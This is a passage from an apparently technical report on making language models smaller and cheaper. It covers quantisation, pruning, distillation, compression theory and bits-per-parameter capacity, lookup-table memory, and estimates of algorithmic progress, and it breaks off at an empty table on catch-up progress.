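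Most of these losses occur because the developer rounds the parameters after training. In quantisation-aware training, the model computes its predictions with rounded parameters throughout, while the developer applies the updates to an unrounded copy. The parameters can then adjust to the rounding. This makes the finished model cheaper to run but not cheaper to train.

Maskey and colleagues used this method from almost the start of training to compare three models whose parameters each take up about 7.8 GB.

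| Test | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Programming (HumanEval Instruct) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |

The 1-bit and 4-bit models did about equally well overall, and both were far better than the 16-bit one. The researchers' formula for a model's effective size helps explain this:

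> Effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ 3.32))

With the scale factors included, the models use 16, 4.25 and 1.25 bits per parameter, and the formula gives them effective sizes of 4.0, 8.7 and 9.7 billion parameters. Most of the benefit comes from going from 16 bits to 4, and going from 4 to 1 adds little.

This comparison is limited in two ways. The three models take up equal memory, but by the rule of thumb for training, the 31-billion-parameter model needed almost eight times as much computation as the smallest. They were also trained on only 150 billion tokens, and with more training the 1-bit parameters might run out of capacity before the others. *pQuant* (2026) compared models with equal numbers of parameters and found that standard 1-bit and three-value models predicted text less well than 16-bit ones at every size tested, up to 1.3 billion parameters.

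Developers can also convert a finished model, as prism-ml did with Qwen3.6-27B. Its Ternary Bonsai 27B stores each parameter as −1, 0 or 1. With scale factors, it takes 1.71 bits per parameter in theory, or 5.9 GB in total, though current software needs 7.2 GB. It averaged 80.5 on the 15 tests, compared with 85.1 for the original and 72.7 for the conventional 2.8-bit file. A 1.125-bit version of 3.9 GB, small enough for a high-end phone, averaged 76.1. The three-value version lost only 2 points in mathematics, but 9 on the customer-service test that Jang and colleagues used and almost 10 on a test of following detailed instructions. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) presents another way to convert reasoning models to three values, which costs much less than retraining them.

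### Whether heavily trained models are harder to quantise

In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 small models and found that quantisation after training did more damage to those trained on more tokens per parameter. They suggested that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so rounding destroys more of it. Beyond some point, extra training data would make the quantised model worse, which is a particular concern for laptop models.

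Developers train small models on very large amounts of data so that they are cheap to run. Kumar and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes best use of training compute. If training on more data still made models harder to quantise at that scale, the models best suited to a laptop would be the hardest to quantise.

Later work points instead to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update during training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) followed models of up to 32 billion parameters through training on as many as 15 trillion tokens. In one 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly constant over trillions of tokens and rose sharply only near the end, when the developer reduced the learning rate. The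 researchers then trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and quantisation harmed them all about equally. Kumar and colleagues had varied the learning-rate schedule along with the amount of data, which probably explains much of their result.

This is good news for anyone hoping to run strong models on small machines, because developers can change the schedule. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also found that averaging several versions of a model reduces the damage. It is less clear how the best precision changes with scale. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the best precision for training is mostly independent of the compute budget, whereas *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) predicts that it rises with the budget. If it does rise, 1-bit training may look better in small experiments than it would for a frontier model.

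### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters that contribute little. Developers can remove whole components, which saves memory directly. For example, one version of GLM-5.2 ran on four small desktops with 15% of its experts removed.

Deleting scattered parameters saves less space, because the file also has to record which ones remain. A simple map of these takes one bit per original parameter. If a developer deletes half the parameters of a 4-bit model, the rest take 2 bits per original parameter and the map takes 1, so the file shrinks by a quarter rather than a half.

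Quantisation already does some pruning, because it rounds small parameters to zero. This affected about 2% of parameters in Radio's larger 4-bit test models and affects 30% in Ternary Bonsai 27B. Even at 30%, storing a map of the zeros doesn't save space. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) calculates that a format with such a map would need 1.83 bits per parameter, compared with 1.75 for packing five values into each byte. Because the savings from pruning and quantisation overlap, multiplying them would overstate the combined saving.

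### Distillation

In distillation, researchers call the small model the "student" and the larger one the "teacher". In ordinary training, a text offers one correct next token at each point. After "The capital of Australia is", the correct answer is "Canberra" and every other token counts as equally wrong. A teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 2%, so the student learns which wrong answers are nearly right. The student's loss at each token is

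> Loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which its owner always has and which anyone can compute from an open-weight model.

A student can also train on the teacher's written answers. The developer gives the teacher a set of problems, keeps the good solutions along with any visible reasoning, and trains the student to predict that text. This needs only the text, so it can work even if the teacher is available only as an online service.

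The best-known case of distillation is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used it to prepare about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, and trained six existing open-weight models on them. On the 2024 AIME problems, R1 scored 79.8%, and the trained models with 32, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, instead of R1's examples. That model scored only 47.0%.

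The training was cheap. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them with the 32-billion-parameter student would take 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The data-centre chip assumed earlier would take about 22 days to do this, costing roughly $1,600. This estimate excludes the teacher and the student's original training, which cost far more. AIME measures a narrow skill, so the scores do not show that this student retained nine tenths of R1's general ability.

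Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied distillation from probabilities as a replacement for ordinary pre-training. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured cross-entropy loss, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each token of real text. Their law has the form

> Student's loss = teacher's loss + gap × (A ÷ parameters^α + B ÷ tokens^β)^γ

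where A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The factor "gap" grows as the teacher improves relative to the student. A better teacher therefore helps up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it well and gets worse.

Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough data and computation, ordinary training always matched distillation. If the developer had to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training was better even below the threshold.

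The computation needed to run the teacher helps explain these conditions. Training the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 2 trillion tokens took 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. Running a 70-billion-parameter teacher on the same text to supply probabilities takes another 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which brings the total to almost four times that of ordinary training. With that much computation, the student could instead train without a teacher on 7.8 trillion tokens. A developer can avoid much of the extra computation by saving the teacher's probabilities and reusing them for several students.

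These results are consistent with the R1 case, because Busbridge and colleagues measured how well a student predicts general text, whereas DeepSeek taught existing models a particular way of solving problems. Distillation and quantisation also overlap. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) found that the best way to retrain a low-bit reasoning model is to distil from a teacher.

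### How much further shrinking can go

Quantisation has limited room to shrink models further. Going from 16 bits to 1 can shrink a model by a factor of at most 16, and common files are already smaller by a factor of three or four. For Qwen3.6-27B, going from the 17.6 GB file to the 3.9 GB one shrinks the model by a further factor of 4.5 and lowers its score on prism-ml's tests by 9 points. A forecaster can count that reduction once, but cannot project it as a yearly trend.

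Distillation has no such known limit, because the student can have any number of parameters. But Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation cannot make a student better than a model of its size could become by training on unlimited ordinary data. Nobody knows how good a model of a given size can get, and small models were still improving quickly in 2026. The limit depends on how compactly a model can store what it learns, and rate–distortion theory applies here too.

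## Learning as compression and how small a capable model could be

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, so information theory bears on how small a capable model could be. It gives a rough minimum size for a model that must remember a given quantity of facts, but no useful minimum for reasoning skill, and it puts almost no limit on how much computation a model needs.

### Why predicting text amounts to compressing it

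Compressors save space by giving short codes to likely messages and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a message with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits for 1/8.

Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. As Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, the software starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, divides that part among all possible second tokens, and so on. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to the four tokens of "The cat sat down":

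| Token | Probability | Bits | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| cat | 1/8 | 3 | 0.625 to 0.65625 |
| sat | 1/2 | 1 | 0.625 to 0.640625 |
| down | 1/4 | 2 | 0.6328125 to 0.63671875 |

The final interval is 1/256 wide, the product of the four probabilities. It contains exactly the numbers whose binary digits after the point begin with 10100010, so these 8 bits encode the text. A decoder with the same model computes the same probabilities, finds the token whose part of the interval contains the number, and repeats this for each later token. With less convenient probabilities, the code can take up to 2 bits more, but this overhead applies to the whole text, not to each token (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts*).

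The same text takes 128 bits when stored as ordinary characters. A model that had learned nothing and gave equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens would need 16.6 bits per token, or 66 bits in total.

Over a long text, the average code length is the average of −log₂ p, which is the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in pre-training. Pre-training is therefore a search for the parameters that compress the training text best. Llama 2 7B's perplexity of 5.47 means it can encode its test text in log₂ 5.47 = 2.45 bits per token.

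### Counting the parameters as part of the file

The 8 bits are useless to anyone who doesn't have the model. A fair comparison with an ordinary compressor therefore uses a two-part code:

> Total size = size of the model + size of the data encoded with the model

Delétang and colleagues measured both versions on three datasets of 1 GB each: Wikipedia text, greyscale patches of photographs, and recorded English speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The figures in brackets include the model's parameters, counted at 2 bytes each. LZMA2 is a general-purpose compressor, PNG is an image format, and FLAC is an audio format. Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text.

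| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 (23.0) | 57.9 (57.9) | 29.9 (29.9) |
| PNG | 42.9 (42.9) | 58.5 (58.5) | 32.2 (32.2) |
| FLAC | 89.5 (89.5) | 61.9 (61.9) | 30.9 (30.9) |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 17.0 (17.7) | 215.8 (216.5) | 228.2 (228.9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 (1,409) | 53.4 (1,453) | 23.1 (1,423) |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 (14,008) | 48.0 (14,048) | 21.0 (14,021) |

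(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.)

Chinchilla compresses text, images and speech better than the conventional tools if the compressed size excludes its parameters. Including them makes the compressed file 140 times the size of the original. When parameters are included, a tiny transformer trained on Wikipedia produces the smallest file for Wikipedia text, but it more than doubles the size of images and speech.

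With enough data, the large model would save more space than its parameters take up. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 GB, and it saves 14.7 percentage points more than LZMA2, so it would reach that point at about 950 GB of similar text. Delétang and colleagues found the same pattern in small models. Each dataset had a best model size, beyond which extra parameters took up more space than they saved, and this size grew with the dataset.

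### Whether better compression means higher test scores

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 open models from many developers, most with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how many bits each model needed, on average, to encode each character of web pages, Python code and mathematical papers. They chose recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen in training, and gave every model the same 1,900 tokens of context. They compared these measurements with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

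The relationship was close to a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 between bits per character and average score (−1 would be a perfect line). A model's score typically differed from the line's prediction by about 3 points. Within each of the three subjects, the correlation was about −0.95. It was much weaker when the text did not match the subject, for example when the researchers compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had probably seen some of the test questions.

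The finding applies only to base models, which have not been post-trained, so it doesn't cover the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. More training compute also tends to improve both compression and scores, so the correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other. Quantisation offers a partial counterexample. When Young rounded the weights of Llama 2 7B to 3 bits, its loss rose by only 0.14 bits per token, but its score in school mathematics fell by almost half. A few badly predicted tokens can make a solution wrong while hardly changing the average loss.

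### What a model has to discard

The compression described so far is lossless, since the decoder recovers every character. A trained model on its own is a lossy summary of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At about 4 bytes per token, the training text takes up 60 TB, while the parameters take up 16 GB at 16 bits each. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, a model of this size, compresses Wikipedia text to 8.1% of its original size. Even at that rate, the training data would take up almost 5 TB, about 300 times the size of the model.

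The information bottleneck is a theory of what a good lossy summary should keep. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, compare it to an MP3 file, which omits sounds that people can't hear. For a language model, let X be the preceding text, Y the text that follows, and Z the model's internal representation, the numbers it computes as it reads X. The best representation minimises

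> I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The first term counts everything the representation retains about the preceding text, and the second counts the part that helps predict what follows. The constant β sets how much weight each bit of prediction gets. In a novel, the main character's name is worth keeping for hundreds of pages, but the exact wording of an early description of the weather is not.

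A representation Z can't contain more information about the following text Y than about the preceding text X, because X is its only source. The ratio I(Y;Z) ÷ I(X;Z) is therefore at most 1, and it equals 1 if Z keeps only information relevant to Y. Conklin and colleagues use a ratio of 1 as their bound on compression, though they note that the true limit can be stricter.

They followed three sizes of OLMo2, a family of models whose developers also published copies saved during training. In the first phase, the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters gained information about the following text. In the second, which began around the time the loss levelled off, they shed irrelevant information about the preceding text and moved towards the bound. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but never approached the bound. It fluctuated for much of the remaining training and slowly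 drifted away.

This may mean that a model needs more than a billion parameters to summarise varied web text efficiently. But the study measured the numbers a model computes while reading, not the size of its parameter file, and three models are too few to locate a threshold. The theory is also contested. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work on simpler networks in which the compression phase depended on a design detail, and other work in which networks generalised without compressing.

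Their paper also partly tests the link that Huang and colleagues reported. Across 47 open-weight models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. This is much weaker than the correlation Huang and colleagues found, but it concerns a different kind of compression, so it neither confirms nor refutes their result. The amount of information about which answers people prefer predicted scores better, with a correlation of 0.76.

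### How much a parameter can store

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people to find out how many facts a model can hold. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random, so a model could not infer them from anything else. Given the number of options for each detail, one person's details amount to about 48 bits, not counting the name. The birth date accounts for 16 of these because it is one of 67,200 possibilities.

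Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits of such facts per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, in varying words. They could also use the facts to answer questions, not just repeat the training sentences. With 100 appearances per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorise. They trained small models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn, and calculated how many bits the trained model saved in encoding them. As they added data, the saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised this capacity by only 9%. On real text, models memorised until they reached capacity and then increasingly learned general patterns.

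The figure depends on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random labels in which another kind of transformer stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the measurements give the following totals:

| What the model stores | Bits per parameter | Total for 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 25 billion bits (3.2 GB) |
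| Facts seen about 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits (1.8 GB) |
| Facts seen about 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits (0.9 GB) |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 5.5 billion bits (0.7 GB) |
| Facts seen about 1,000 times, after rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 4.9 billion bits (0.6 GB) |

The last row, also from Allen-Zhu and Li, looks worse than the small losses most benchmarks show at 4 bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li used only one quantisation method, and their models were full of facts. Rounding to 8 bits caused no loss.

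Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together, about 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. If so, a 7-billion-parameter model could in principle hold all of that knowledge, but not the wording, which would take up about 10 GB even at Llama 3 8B's compression rate.

These capacities give a minimum size:

> Minimum parameters = bits of facts required ÷ bits stored per parameter

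Suppose an ability depends on the contents of 1,000 specialist books of 150,000 words each. At the 0.7 bits per word implied by the estimate for Wikipedia and textbooks, the books contain about 100 million bits of facts, which would fit in 50 million parameters, or 500 million even if specialist books were ten times as dense. Phones can already run larger models than that, so the space needed to store facts is unlikely to prevent a model with a narrow ability from running on modest hardware.

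The calculation assumes that the developer trains the model for the purpose. In ordinary web text, important facts appear rarely and are mixed with a lot of junk. When each fact appeared 100 times in training but seven eighths of the tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without it. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

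### Why the minimum applies to facts and not to reasoning

A model has to store the year a particular museum opened, because nobody can deduce it. For a skill, a short procedure can replace an enormous table. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, while the instructions for long multiplication fit on a page. A better way to teach multiplication can therefore make a model smaller, but no teaching method reduces the number of bits in a list of unrelated dates.

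In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) found this difference in released models. Li wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Among 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score much better than active parameters did, which suggests the facts are spread across all the experts.

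Li then tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size, using 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by 0.13 points per month, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other researchers had found that the size needed for a given score on general benchmarks halves every 3.5 months. If knowledge had followed that trend, scores would have risen by 1.29 points per month. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that requires more reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points per month.

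Slow progress is still possible, even though Li's estimate is not distinguishable from zero. The top of its 95% confidence interval is 0.33 points per month, or about 4 points per year. At that rate, the fitted relationship between size and score implies that a model could match the previous year's knowledge with a little over half the parameters. If knowledge followed the trend for general benchmarks, the model would need less than a tenth. Models that often decline to answer also score lower than their knowledge warrants, so changes in developers' refusal policies could hide some progress.

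A forecaster should therefore apply different rates to the two parts of an ability. A 30-billion-parameter model scores about 24 percentage points lower on these questions than a trillion-parameter model, according to Li's fit. Better training will probably close that gap slowly, even if the small model soon catches up in mathematics.

### Moving facts out of memory and onto disk

A model doesn't have to keep every fact in its parameters. With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's context. The text of English Wikipedia, at 4.5 billion words, is less than 30 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Li cites earlier research in which retrieval supplied less popular facts that models could not recall. Retrieval has drawbacks, since the passages take up context and the model must generate a useful search query, but anyone can add it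 to a finished model.

Another approach builds a lookup table into the model. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek. At certain layers, a fixed formula converts the last few tokens, such as the parts of a name, into row numbers in a very large table. The model fetches those rows and calculates how much of their content to mix into its own computation. The table adds billions of parameters but almost no arithmetic, because each token uses only a few rows.

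Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter model containing such a table with a mixture of experts that had the same total parameters and training compute. The table raised scores by 3.4 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. They attribute the gains to the first layers no longer having to reconstruct common phrases and names, which leaves more layers for reasoning. The best design gave the table 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle for any one token. Models that gave it a much larger share did worse, and the researchers conclude that memory cannot replace computation.

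The table can sit in slow storage because its row numbers depend only on the text. The software can therefore work out which rows it needs before the model starts on a token, and fetch them while the earlier layers run. With a mixture of experts, it can't identify the experts it needs until the calculation reaches them. Cheng and colleagues kept a 100-billion-parameter table in a server's main memory, outside the graphics chips, and lost less than 3% in speed.

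DeepSeek has since released a model that uses this design, with 196 billion parameters in two tables at layers 1 and 14 (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). In *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines*, Huang and Liu (2026) moved both tables, which total 203 GB, from main memory to four solid-state disks. The model took at most 1.4% longer per token, and main memory use fell from 212 to 34 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte). A disk read takes 2 to 4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for layer 14 because it needs its rows about 9 milliseconds after the calculation starts. Layer 1 needs its rows after only 0.3 milliseconds, so the software keeps frequently used rows in the graphics chips' memory.

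Each token uses 48 rows of 264 bytes. Disks read in blocks of 4 KiB, so this means reading at most about 200 KB per token, compared with the 11.4 GB that Colibrì read from disk to run GLM-5.2. Huang and Liu used a server with four data-centre chips and many simultaneous users, but the task might be easier on a laptop with one user. At 5 tokens per second, a 40-layer model spends about 5 milliseconds on each layer, so there would be time for a disk read even for the table at layer 1.

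Lookup tables therefore let a model hold more knowledge without a proportional increase in fast memory. The tables still need storage, and the developer has to train them together with the model. Forecasts for models of this kind should give separate figures for fast memory and disk space.

### Does compression imply that capable AI will be cheap?

Reasoning skill may well fit in a small program, but that program would not necessarily be cheap to run, because even a short program can take an extremely long time to finish. Some people therefore go too far when they argue that if intelligence is a form of compression, a capable mind must have a short description, so capable AI will eventually be small and cheap.

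A chess program of a few hundred lines, for example, could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game. But chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, and a data-centre chip that could check 4 × 10¹⁴ positions per second would need over 10¹⁷ years to check them all. Practical chess programs use far more code or many learned parameters, which makes them longer but faster.

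Language models involve a similar trade. Delétang and colleagues mention prequential coding, a method that counts the size of the training program instead of the size of the parameters. The receiver repeats the training while decoding the data and ends up with the same model. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the first section's example, a short training program could replace a 16 GB file, but running it would take one chip more than seven years.

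The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, however long that program takes to run. Morris and colleagues note that it is uncomputable, meaning that no procedure can find it for all data. A developer therefore can't prove in general that a model is as small as possible, and a short program for some skill may exist that no training method can find.

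The argument is stronger within one type of model. Halving the size of a standard transformer roughly halves the computation per token, but the smaller model may need longer training and may write more tokens to solve the same problem. Estimating how much computation an ability requires takes other evidence, such as the record of past training runs.

### Whether compression rewards memory more than handling new problems

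Critics of the comparison between compression and intelligence object that a good compressor may only have memorised its data, whereas an intelligent system can handle new situations. Zhang and colleagues' measurements include a likely example of memorisation. Moving from Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3 8B reduced the compressed size of mathematics problems, code and Wikipedia text by 6% to 11%, but it reduced the compressed size of Shakespeare's works by two thirds, from 14.0% of the original to 4.7%. The larger model had probably memorised much of Shakespeare, which would be little evidence of how well it understands other plays.

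Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 models on text and other data from 2017 to 2023. Many were clearly worse at compressing material from after their training data ended than older material. The first LLaMA models, whose data mostly ended in 2020, got worse at compressing BBC news published after that year. Llama 2 remained steady on news published up to September 2022, when its own data ended, and then declined too. Compression worsened much less on scientific papers, perhaps because new findings appear in a familiar form.

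Defenders can reply that memory doesn't explain how Chinchilla, trained mainly on text, compressed photographs and speech better than PNG and FLAC. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters. But Li and colleagues found that none of their models compressed images or audio well, which weakens the reply. Both groups tested Llama 2, so differences in how they prepared the data probably matter a lot.

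A better reply is that the objection applies mainly to data the model has already seen. Huang and colleagues used recent text for this reason and still found a close link between compression and test scores. But recent web pages and code mostly contain new examples of familiar things, and so do the benchmarks. The link therefore supports forecasts about familiar work, such as routine programming, more than forecasts about original research or new types of attack. Forecasting those requires tests that were written after the model's training ended and that differ in kind from earlier ones.

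## Measuring the fall in training compute from the record of past models

Published estimates of the yearly fall in training compute needed for a given ability range from about 3× to 60×. They all compare past models from different dates, but much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things. A forecaster therefore has to know how each estimate works before choosing one.

Some studies give a halving time and others a yearly factor. The conversion is

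> Yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 8 months means the training compute required falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, 3.6 months means a factor of 10, and 2 months means 64. The yearly factors multiply, so a 10× fall each year becomes 100× in two years.

### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took a standard scaling law and let parameters and tokens become more effective each year:

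> Loss = E + A ÷ (parameters × p^t)^α + B ÷ (tokens × d^t)^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers fit the constants A, B, α and β and the yearly factors p and d to past models. If d is 2, one token has the same effect as two tokens a year earlier. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of p × d each year. For example, if the parameters needed halve every 24 months and the tokens every 12, then p is 1.41 and d is 2. The compute needed then falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, or by half every 8 months.

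The data came from about 200 papers and the researchers' own tests of 25 models. They covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, amount of training data, date and loss on at least one of three standard text collections. The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of a model left out of the fit. Their preferred version, which sets E to zero because the data could not determine it, gave a halving time of 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3). This is 2.7× per year (1.8× to 6.3×), and people usually round it to 3×.

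The true uncertainty is probably larger. When the researchers pooled the ten best versions of the formula, the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, reports a recalculation with updated data that kept the central estimate at 3× a year but put the interval at 1.5× to 64×.

A smooth yearly rate also hides sudden jumps. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2×, meaning older designs needed 7.2 times as much training compute to match it. This gain equals almost two years of progress at the average rate.

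They warn against extrapolating the trend too far. From 2014 to 2023 it implies a total gain of about 22,000×, but their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000× gain. They found no compelling evidence that a developer could make an extremely small model match a much larger one by using every modern method.

### How differences between developers bias the estimate

The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this assumption is false and can bias the result in either direction.

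Suppose one developer has excellent methods and trains on little data, while another has poor methods and makes up for them with a lot of data. Their models end up with similar losses, so a fit that assumes equal methods will show almost no benefit from extra data. The estimate of algorithmic progress will then be too high, because it will include some of the fall in loss that came from larger datasets over the years. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit will overestimate the effect of data and underestimate algorithmic progress.

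A simplified version of the formula, which leaves out E and the number of parameters, shows how large the error could be:

> ln(loss) = constant − β × ln(tokens) − c × t

The yearly factor for data is e^(c ÷ β), so it depends heavily on β, the effect of scale. β is about 0.37 in experiments that change the amount of data while holding the methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the fit by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. If loss falls by 4% a year at a fixed amount of data, c is about 0.04, and progress is 2.7× a year with a β of 0.04 but only 1.1× with a β of 0.37.

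Whitfill therefore suggests, as a first pass, that the study overstated progress by a factor of about nine. This factor applies to the exponent, c ÷ β, not to the yearly multiplier. Correcting for it would lengthen the halving time for total compute from 8.4 months to more than six years.

The simulations used the study's real dates and dataset sizes, with a true rate of 45% a year. The fit estimated the rate at 93% when better methods tended to be used with less data (a correlation of −0.5) and at 16.5% when they tended to be used with more (a correlation of 0.5). Whitfill cautions that these figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ. The gap between 0.37 and 0.04 could also have other causes, and the original study attributes it to the scale of the models in its data.

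Progress as slow as 1.1× a year is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons between models. Anson Ho, who takes the criticism seriously, notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test. He calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year. The comparison is also imperfect, because some of the gain may come from distillation, but it makes the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill's argument unlikely.

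### One ability score from many benchmarks

Loss on ordinary text says little about the abilities that developers add in post-training. Benchmarks measure those abilities better, but most become too easy within a year or two, so no single benchmark can show a long trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into one scale. They assumed that

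> Score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty))

where S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. With 1,324 scores from 179 models, there was enough overlap to compare models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI's general index uses the same approach.

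The researchers then related ability to training compute:

> Ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The constant k measures how much a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe. Methods don't vary within such a family, which avoids part of the problem that Whitfill describes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models at each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

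This estimate is based on only three model families, all from Meta with four models each, because no others had enough data to estimate k. The table shows how much the result depends on k.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 50× |
| All models, ignoring their dates | 0.22 | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
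| All models, with a yearly trend | About 0.12 | 20× | 7× to 40× |

(The last k follows from the other figures that the paper gives for that fit.)

A lower k means that less of the improvement came from compute and more from better methods. The fourth row probably understates the effect of better methods. Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so a fit that ignores dates attributes some of the benefit of the methods to compute. The fit in the fifth row is meant to separate the two, but they rose together too closely to be separated well with this data.

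Two other choices changed the estimate less. Including distilled models, which the main estimate leaves out, gave 5× a year. Following the models with the highest b, rather than the most capable models, gave 9× a year.

### The cheapest model at each level of ability

A simpler method needs no formula for the effect of compute. Aaron Scher used it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Scher measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. A slope of 1 means the compute needed falls tenfold each year.

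| Index threshold | Record-setting models | Slope | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
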